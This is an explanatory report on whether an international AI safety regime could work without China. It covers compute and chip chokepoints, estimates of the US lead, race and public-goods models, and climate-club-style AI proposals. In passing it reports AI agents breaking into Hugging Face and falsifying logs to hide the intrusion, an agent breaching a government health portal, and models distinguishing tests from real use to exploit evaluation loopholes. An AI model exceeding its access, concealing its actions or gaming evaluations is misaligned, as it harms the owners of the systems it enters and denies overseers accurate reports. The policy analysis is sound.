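# Whether an international AI safety regime could function without China's participation

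## Background: who makes advanced AI and what a safety regime would do

An international AI safety regime would be a set of rules, procedures and bodies through which states jointly try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from accidents, loss of human control over a system, and deliberate misuse. Such a regime would not need a treaty. The groups of states that coordinate their exports of nuclear and missile technology rely on political commitments alone. As of early December 2026, no such regime covers AI worldwide. One dispute over how to build one is whether a group of other states could set rules that make the world safer without the participation of China, which is second only to the United States in AI.

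### Frontier models and the harm governments fear

The rules under discussion mostly concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model that was at the frontier last year is usually ordinary today. Current frontier models are general-purpose. The same model can write software, answer biology questions and, when it runs as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.

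A developer trains such a model by passing an enormous amount of data through a network of artificial neurons and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and can be saved as a file after training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or alter the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Publication is in practice irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies.

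*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. A safety regime would deal with malicious use and malfunctions and leave jobs to other policy. The report says several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

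Malfunction became less hypothetical in 2026. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites Reuters reporting that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide the intrusion. VOA adds that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Neither target belonged to a rival of the United States. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

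### Compute, and why two countries matter most

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary of the safety report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Finishing in a month would take roughly 40,000 such chips running at full speed, and in practice many more, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. So, at least for now, a frontier model requires a very large building full of specialised hardware that only a few firms can make. Many proposals for governing AI start from this fact, because chips are easier to count than ideas or software.

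Most AI hardware is in the United States. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves just under a fifth for all other countries. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a similar White House figure of 74% for the American share, though the White House is not a neutral source.

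Frontier model development is concentrated in fewer countries than chip hosting is. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The count covers only models in that database and divides each multinational model among the countries involved. Rules that reached every developer in these two countries would therefore reach almost everyone who trains frontier models.

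The United States is far ahead of China in AI hardware and revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

American and Chinese models are closer in performance than these figures suggest. Kumari, drawing on *Fortune* magazine, writes that American companies are only months ahead and that Chinese developers get more work out of each chip. She also cites the measurement firm Larridin, which says certain Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models are still better at the hardest tasks. Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year,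 more than the American share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talk of cooperation.

### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip passes through many companies before it is used to train a model. The table follows the account in *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, except for the last row, which comes from Epoch AI.

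| Step | What happens there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Firms mine and refine the metals that the industry needs | China above all in refining; also Australia, Chile, Peru, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and others |
| Design | Engineers lay out the chip's circuits | United States (Nvidia, AMD) |
| Design software | Programs draw and check circuits too complex to draw by hand | United States (Synopsys) and Europe (Siemens) |
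| Lithography machines | Machines print the circuits on silicon with light | Netherlands (ASML, a near-monopoly) |
| Pure materials and other machinery | Suppliers equip and feed the factories | Japan |
| Logic chips | Factories make the processors that do the arithmetic | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| Memory chips | Factories make the chips that hold the data | South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) |
| Packaging and testing, for chips in general | Plants enclose the finished chips, connect them and check them | China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore, Mexico |
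| Data centres | Owners install the chips by the thousand and run them | United States: five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |

Two of these steps, lithography and memory production, come up often in arguments about China. Lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) print finer circuits than older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV), and finer circuits allow more computing per chip. The critical kind of memory chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers so that it can feed data to an AI chip quickly. Without enough HBM, even an advanced processor sits idle much of the time.

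The 71% in the last row is the share owned by five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), in any country. The 72% in the previous section is the share located in the United States, including what other companies own. A government that wants to regulate data centres has to decide whether to regulate by ownership or by location.

A step in the chip supply chain that only a few firms can perform is a chokepoint, because whoever governs those firms can cut others off. Real Instituto Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Most of those that matter for advanced AI chips are in the United States and in places allied or friendly to it, but no single government controls them all. Washington controls the designs but depends on a Dutch firm for the machines that print circuits onto chips, a Taiwanese firm for the factories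 and two Korean firms for the memory.

China also has a chokepoint, at the raw-materials end of the supply chain. It does 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and almost 90% of the refining. It is also starting to build a separate chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips for the domestic market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### What a safety regime might do

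People who call for an AI safety regime have quite different jobs in mind for it. Five recur in the proposals.

A regime could require common tests before release. States would agree on which abilities are dangerous, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, how to test for them, and what a developer must do when a model passes the threshold. Without common tests, a developer facing strict examiners in one country would have a reason to move to another with lax ones. The science of testing is still unreliable. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

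Incident reporting is more modest, since it requires states only to communicate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they need technical staff to run the exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would have governments notify each other only when an incident does serious damage to people, property or the economy, for example if an AI system knocked a hospital offline by accident. Reporting also requires a definition of an incident. In written comments carried by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

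Limits on training go much further. A regime could cap the compute used to train a single model, or require a licence for training runs above some number of operations. It could also restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kumari reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks governments might one day agree to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad agreement to slow the whole field would be much harder, because the gain from secretly breaking it could be enormous. In his view, any deal must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would give no existential military advantage.

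A regime could also set minimum security standards for model weights, much as states do for nuclear material, and inspect developers against them. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and needs only the hardware to run the model, without the safeguards the developer built around it. Security standards can't protect weights that have already been published, so a regime that aims to prevent theft must also have a policy on open-weight models.

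The remaining task is to deny dangerous capabilities to outsiders. Members would withhold advanced chips, the machines that make them, or access to the most capable models from anyone they do not trust. Hardly anyone objects to denying these to criminal groups, but the outsider may also be a state. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, and block remote use of foreign data centres. He believes this could widen the American lead (the number of months by which its best models are ahead of China's) over the next three to five years. His company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers that these measures would hold back.

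### What exists in late 2026

Several international arrangements touch on these tasks. A series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on an advisory panel with a Chinese nominee and makes no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the technology and its effects. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will host in Shanghai, had 38 founding members by November 2026. That month China became the first of them to approve its founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In December 2025 the United States and a group of partners signed Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on the chip supply chain. In September 2026 the United States and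 China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. In Shenzhen that November, their presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, by the US Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these arrangements binds the developers of frontier models worldwide. Most restraints on developers are self-imposed. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary, but note that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. The two leading powers are not close to a treaty either, and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable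 future".

### The question and the two camps

Some therefore want to begin without China. They propose a club of states that gives its members a benefit it can withhold from outsiders. Citing the chokepoints in the table, they argue that members who control the best chips and the machines that make them can set safety rules among themselves, keep their lead while following those rules, and admit other states on conditions. Amodei's plan roughly follows this approach, starting with coordination among AI companies in democratic countries and later seeking global coordination that includes authoritarian governments. Others argue that excluding China would speed up the development of its own chip industry, encourage smuggling and other evasion, and deprive the rules of legitimacy in most of the world. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the point about legitimacy in Shanghai in July,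 saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and the Chinese government, which wants the chip restrictions lifted, has as clear a stake in this question as the American companies do.

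## What it would mean for a regime to function without China

Whether a regime could function without China depends on its purpose and on what China does instead of joining. A group of states could run common safety tests without China for years, but a cap on training that left out China, the second-largest developer, would stop working once China caught up.

### Tasks and degrees of absence

Proposals give a regime five jobs, which serve four purposes. Common tests and security standards raise safety among members, limits on training slow the frontier, and denial keeps dangerous capability from outsiders. Incident reporting helps contain harm that crosses borders, such as an escaped agent or a cyberattack of unclear origin.

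China's absence can also take several forms. The members may exclude it by design, as they would if the regime existed to keep chips out of Chinese hands. China may decline an invitation to join. It may follow some of the rules informally without becoming a member. Or it may lead a rival body with its own rules and members, which the World AI Cooperation Organization could become. These forms can overlap. For example, China could decline membership and run its own organisation, but still test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, in the same way as everyone else.

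### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Economists can work out how much one absentee matters to a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) sorted public goods by how individual contributions combine, and Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the idea to states.

With a summation good, the total is the sum of everyone's contributions. Cuts in carbon emissions are an example, since a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the flood comes in over the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution decides the result, as it would if one country deflected an asteroid.

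Suppose the members of a club put in 10 units of effort and China would put in 6 if it joined. If China stays out and does nothing, a summation good falls from 16 to 10, a best-shot good stays at 10, and a weakest-link good falls from 6 to zero.

Loss of control over a very powerful AI system is close to a weakest-link problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, argues that one careless project outside an agreement could cancel out the restraint of every state inside it. The team still thinks partial adoption can work, because a coalition that controls the chips, the factories and the cloud services can keep most outsiders from training anything dangerous. But the coalition it describes includes China from early on. Its case for partial adoption therefore applies to outsiders that have few chips and cannot make more,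 not to China, which has its own chip industry.

Preventing smaller accidents is more like a summation good, where each country's efforts add to the total. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on OpenAI models, so stricter American rules might have prevented the break-in without China's cooperation.

The risk of misuse from open-weight models depends most on whichever developer publishes the most capable model with the fewest safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are public, users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that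 the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network.

A club could not prevent a release like that, but it could prepare for one. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar. This kind of defence is partly best-shot, because one developer's model can find a flaw in widely used software and the fix protects everyone who installs the update. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, though this is Anthropic's account of its own product.

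Common testing standards are partly a best-shot good, because one institute can design a good test for others to copy, and partly a summation good, because each developer that applies the test adds some safety. China's absence does less harm here than one might expect, because outsiders can test open-weight Chinese models themselves. In April CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cloud-based chips. But a test conducted after a model is published is too late to stop its release.

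### The arithmetic of slowing down

A cap on the pace of development is the hardest case for a club, and a little algebra shows how much time one can gain. Measure capability in months of the rival's progress. The rival starts at 0 and gains 1 each month. The club starts L months ahead and gains s each month, where s is less than 1. After t months the rival stands at t and the club at L + st, so the rival catches up when

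t = L / (1 − s).

Had the club kept the rival's pace, it would have gained t by then instead of st. Its total delay is therefore (1 − s)t, which equals L whatever s is. With a lead of six months, the possibilities look like this:

| Club's pace, as a share of the rival's | Months until the rival catches up | Total delay by then, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 25% | 8 | 6 |
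| 0 (a full stop) | 6 | 6 |

The club can choose when to use its six months of delay, but it can't gain more time by slowing down more sharply. Researchers may learn more from an extra month with a powerful model than from a month spent waiting for one, which is a reason to save the delay for later.

A club that wants to stay ahead can't use up its whole lead either. If it leads by six months and insists on keeping three, it can slow down by only three. Amodei wrote in his September essay on pacing AI development that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be far enough. She infers from their policies that they want the lead to be as large as possible. If so, they might not be willing to give up any of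 it, however large it became.

By the same arithmetic, rules that slow development only slightly would take a long time to erase a lead. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If this means a 2% slower pace, a rival six months behind would need 300 months, or 25 years, to catch up. The estimate is rough, and a rule that delayed development by three months would use up half the lead at once. Still, the risk of losing the lead gives a club that requires only tests and better security little reason to wait for China.

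### How long the lead is

L is hard to measure because companies release models in steps, so there may be no American model with the same score as the best Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing the Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it biases the gap in one direction or the other, and prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines.

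CAISI fits lines of this kind using a method from school examinations, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model is given an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. With 35 models and 16 benchmarks, CAISI found that the American frontier leads by roughly eight months. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months for V4 Pro. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public, which makes them harder for a developer to train for.

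Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. AISI looked only at cyber skills and found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, whereas open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months in a more recent piece, *China's AI runs on American chips*.

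| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |
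| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models from any country | 4 months on average since January |

The last row often comes up in arguments about China, but it would count an American open model and leave out a Chinese closed one.

Some reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7% in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a service that ranks models by users' votes, where the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as in chess ratings, so a percentage means little. A lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The gap has narrowed,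 but converting it into months would require knowing how fast the scores rise.

Whether China has caught up also depends on which capability is compared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline in July on Arena's rankings, where Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 software flaws, but the American models did on 20. The cyber results are more relevant to a regime concerned with severe harm.

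With a lead of about six months over China, American developers could slow down for six months at most before losing it. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying, both of which would benefit it commercially, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough for a slowdown of the same length. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap under such pressure at up to nine months. A slowdown is still hypothetical. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) notes that several American AI companies have backed some form of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to go along.

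### Whether the follower depends on the leader

The formula assumes that the rival keeps its pace whatever the club does. The MIRI Technical Governance Team assumes much the same when it warns that if only the leading country halted, the second-place country would catch up and keep going. But a rival that learns from those ahead of it should slow down when they do.

Chinese developers seem to learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, twice the actual gap. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models.

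The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers further, though weak, evidence that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Claude models through their public service. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of this kind of copying. Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks, and Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with them, so anyone copying Claude this way would collect few examples of that skill. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had simply put less effort into cyber skills.

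To put dependence into the formula, let d be the share of the rival's pace that comes from learning from the frontier. When the club slows to s, the rival slows to (1 − d) + ds. The gap then closes by (1 − d)(1 − s) each month, and the total delay by the time the rival catches up rises from L to

L / (1 − d).

If d is one half, a six-month lead allows 12 months of delay instead of six. The rival, moving at half pace, needs 24 months to catch up instead of 12.

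That is probably the optimistic end, because d should shrink as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy, and copying alone cannot take it past the frontier. A government also can't count both the longer lead it would gain by stopping copying and the doubling of the delay that comes from the follower's dependence, since these are the same months. If the estimates above are right, a lead of 6.5 months with d at one half allows a delay of 13 months. If the club first stopped all copying, the lead would grow to about 13 months, but the follower would then be independent, so the delay would still be 13 months.

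### Why a close race may erode caution

Once the club has used up its lead, it has a close competitor. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution q between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − q wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

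A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D and has a caution level of q. The second team can overtake only if its own caution is just under q − D, which is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)q. It therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)q ≥ q − D, or q ≤ D/e. If the leader's caution exceeds D/e, the second team does better by overtaking.

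With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a caution of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. A club could therefore reduce the risk by widening its lead. Anthropic makes an informal version of this argument when it warns that companies in a neck-and-neck race would release models faster and skip precautions. But if the measures that widen the lead by 50% also double the enmity, the leader ends up less cautious than before.

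The model is a considerable simplification in which the winner takes everything, each team chooses its level of caution once, and no one can make a binding agreement. Caution also reduces speed one for one, far more than the 1–2% that Astral Codex Ten suggests for the safety rules under discussion. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals' capabilities, but in reality states would need some of that information to check that others keep their promises.

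An American developer's closest competitor is often another American developer, and a lead over China does nothing to ease that race. Common rules can ease it, because each company knows that its domestic competitors must run the same tests. A club can provide this assurance without China, which seems to me the strongest reason to start one early.

### Where absence is fatal and where it is tolerable

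The following assessment covers each of the four tasks under each of the four forms of absence. "Fatal" means the regime would fail at that task even if its members did everything they promised.

| Task | Members exclude China | China refuses an invitation | China adheres informally | China leads a rival body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise safety among members | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable, and Chinese models become safer too | Tolerable, but developers may shop for the laxer tests |
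| Slow the frontier | Fatal once the lead runs out | Fatal once the lead runs out | Tolerable if members can check what China does | Fatal unless both bodies set similar limits |
| Deny capability to outsiders | Tolerable if China is the target; fatal for anything China publishes | The same | Tolerable for denial to criminals and third states | Fatal if the rival body supplies those whom the club refuses |
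| Contain harm that crosses borders | Fatal for incidents involving China, unless a separate channel exists | The same | Tolerable | Tolerable if the two bodies share a channel |

Whether a regime can deny access to AI technology without China's participation depends on who is being denied. Its members can keep advanced chips from China without China's consent if they control the supply. But keeping a dangerous model from criminals requires Chinese developers to withhold their weights, and a regime without China has few ways to make them do so.

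Containing harm requires the least from China. Two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without agreeing on tests, chips or the pace of research. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is separate from any club of countries, so members could exclude China from their rules and keep the channel, as long as the exclusion did not lead Beijing to stop answering.

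Informal adherence looks good in every row, but its value depends on what outsiders can verify. Foreign institutes can test a Chinese model after its release to see whether it meets a common standard, but they can't check a training run in the same way. To rely on China's restraint in training, the members would need inspectors in Chinese data centres or a technical substitute. If China accepted either, it would in effect be taking part in the regime.

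## Clubs of willing states: the theory and the proposals

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or stop them from leaving, so an agreement between states has to survive on its members' own interests. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied what this requires. Each country has to be better off inside the treaty than outside, and any threat against a country that leaves has to be one the others would want to carry out. An AI safety regime would face the same conditions, and the case for starting it as a club borrows heavily from the economics of climate treaties.

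### Why universal treaties attract free-riders

A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting its emissions and still benefits from everyone else's cuts, which economists call free-riding. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates its effect with a simple model. Let γ be the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and θ a country's share of the world economy. A country that cares only about its own welfare counts only the damage it suffers, so it sets a carbon price of θγ. In a world of ten equal countries, each would set its price at a tenth of the level best for all of them together. With national economies of their actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of that level.

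Negotiation achieves little. Nordhaus finds that when countries are identical, no group larger than two or three is stable. To see why, suppose there are ten countries. Each unit of effort by any country raises every country's welfare by 1, and making x units lowers a country's own welfare by x²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit. In a group of m countries that maximises its joint welfare, each member makes m units, because every unit benefits m members.

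| Members of the group | Effort by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

In a group of four or more, a country does better by leaving, even though the remaining members then cut their effort. All ten countries would be far better off in the full group than alone, where each gets 9.5, but a country also gains most by leaving when the group is full. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. Treaties to provide a global public good tend to have few members or weak obligations.

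### What a penalty on outsiders changes

Nordhaus therefore proposes penalizing countries that stay out. In his climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He calls the tariff an external penalty because it works through trade rather than the climate. Members could instead punish a defector by emitting more themselves, but that would hurt them too.

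The club also sets its target before countries decide whether to join. In the ten-country example, if every member must make T units of effort, a country that leaves gains (T − 1)²/2, however many others belong. With a target of 3, leaving gains a country 2, so any penalty above 2 keeps all ten inside, and each gets 25.5. With a target of 5, the penalty must exceed 8. In Nordhaus's larger simulation, only coalitions with minimal emissions cuts were stable without a penalty, but a fairly low tariff brought high participation as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 a ton.

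The required penalty therefore grows faster than the obligation. An AI club that only required its members to run the same tests could probably hold together with a mild penalty, but a club that capped training would need a severe one.

Nordhaus adds that members must be able to penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. A tariff meets this condition more easily than an export ban, because the importing country collects revenue from a tariff, while a country that bans chip exports loses sales.

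The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that worked this way. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes its hard limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, which tightened over time. Members also banned trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so each country that joined left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Developing countries objected to the cost of switching to substitutes, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help pay for it. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations. It is hard to tell how much the trade ban and the fund each contributed. The treaty had an easier task than an AI club would, because industry soon had substitutes for CFCs, whereas a developer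 that gives up training a frontier model has nothing equivalent to sell.

### Three designs for an AI club

Three proposals apply the idea to AI. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), propose that an international body certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) combines safety rules with a promise to share the benefits of AI. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that follow the safety rules could import large numbers of the best chips.

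| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in | Any state whose regulation passes the body's review | The United States and its allies to begin with | US allies, above all those that make chips and chipmaking machines |
| What members owe | Regulate civilian AI to the common standard and enforce it at the border | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep outsiders from undercutting either | Follow an international agency's safeguards and track their chips |
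| What outsiders lose | Markets for goods made with AI, and possibly chips | Chips and cloud computing | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips |
| Whether China may join | Yes, by earning a certificate | The commitments don't rule it out | Unlikely at first; later, if others can verify that it complies |

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Their organisation would likewise audit governments and leave individual AI companies to national regulators. Certified states would refuse to import goods that AI had helped to produce from uncertified states. This penalty would work even against a country that made all its own chips, as long as it wanted to export. Using it against China would be expensive for members, because they buy so much there, and customs officers would struggle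 to tell which goods AI had helped to produce. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a military project could go ahead without a certificate.

O'Keefe's plan uses chips as both a reward and a threat. It is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members would share the benefits of safe frontier AI broadly, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. This would give poorer countries a reason to join besides fear of exclusion, much as the Montreal fund did for refrigeration.

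Belfield's proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, is the most detailed. It would depend on an International AI Agency, which would set safeguards for frontier training and check whether states followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards, unless the exports themselves come under safeguards, and the agreement would apply a similar rule to chips. Belfield thinks it would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

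He would build it in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, among them Nvidia and TSMC. Next they would carry out random audits and establish a chain of custody, so that whoever last held a missing chip had to answer for it. Then they would require features on the chips. One would verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message, since a reply from farther away takes longer to arrive. Another would switch a chip off unless it kept receiving permission to run. Members would not withhold chips from states that ignored the safeguards until the last phase.

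Belfield expects withholding chips to work because they age quickly. A country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long, so it has to keep buying. The rule would also be narrow. He and his co-authors estimated that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made. He also cites "compute havens" as a motive for joining. These are countries that would attract developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract money. States that had regulated their own companies would have little reason to supply chips to a place that undercut them.

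He admits that the agreement could encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, would split the world into those allowed to have the technology and those not, and could antagonise China. He considers the last objection partly unfair, because existing export controls already cut China off from advanced chips and his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

This is a problem for any club that hopes to bring China in. In Nordhaus's model, a country weighs the cost of joining against the penalty for staying out, so a penalty it suffers either way gives it no reason to join. The United States restricts chip sales to China whatever China does about safety, so the restrictions currently give Beijing no reason to adopt safety rules. The club would have to promise China chips if it complied, and Beijing would have to believe the promise. But a government that withholds chips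 to stay ahead militarily would be reluctant to make that promise. Belfield's own International AI Agency would face a similar problem. He thinks it will probably start without China, partly because of rivalry with Washington and fear of Chinese espionage. Better AI safety practice in China would not remove either of these obstacles.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a club without China doesn't have to assume that China will join. It can also rest on keeping China behind for long enough, as in Amodei's plan. In that form, it runs roughly as follows:

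1. The club controls an input that outsiders need in order to build frontier models.
2. It can deny them that input for long enough to matter.
3. Its members obey the safety rules themselves.
4. They stay together even when denial costs them money.
5. Third countries neither pass the input on to outsiders nor give developers a refuge from the rules.

If all five hold, the club can make frontier AI safer without China.

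The concentration of the chip industry is good evidence that the club controls an input to AI. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. His whole argument assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. If developers learned to use much less, or to spread a training run over many small sites, he says the case for his scenarios would be much weaker.

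Whether denial lasts depends on how fast China's own industry has grown since the controls on chips began in October 2022, and on how much computing China has obtained by smuggling or renting. In 2024, Belfield judged that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Huawei's small output of AI chips suggests that he has been right about hardware so far, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. A club that wants to slow down needs denial to preserve its lead in models, and a lead in hardware is useful only as far as it helps to do that.

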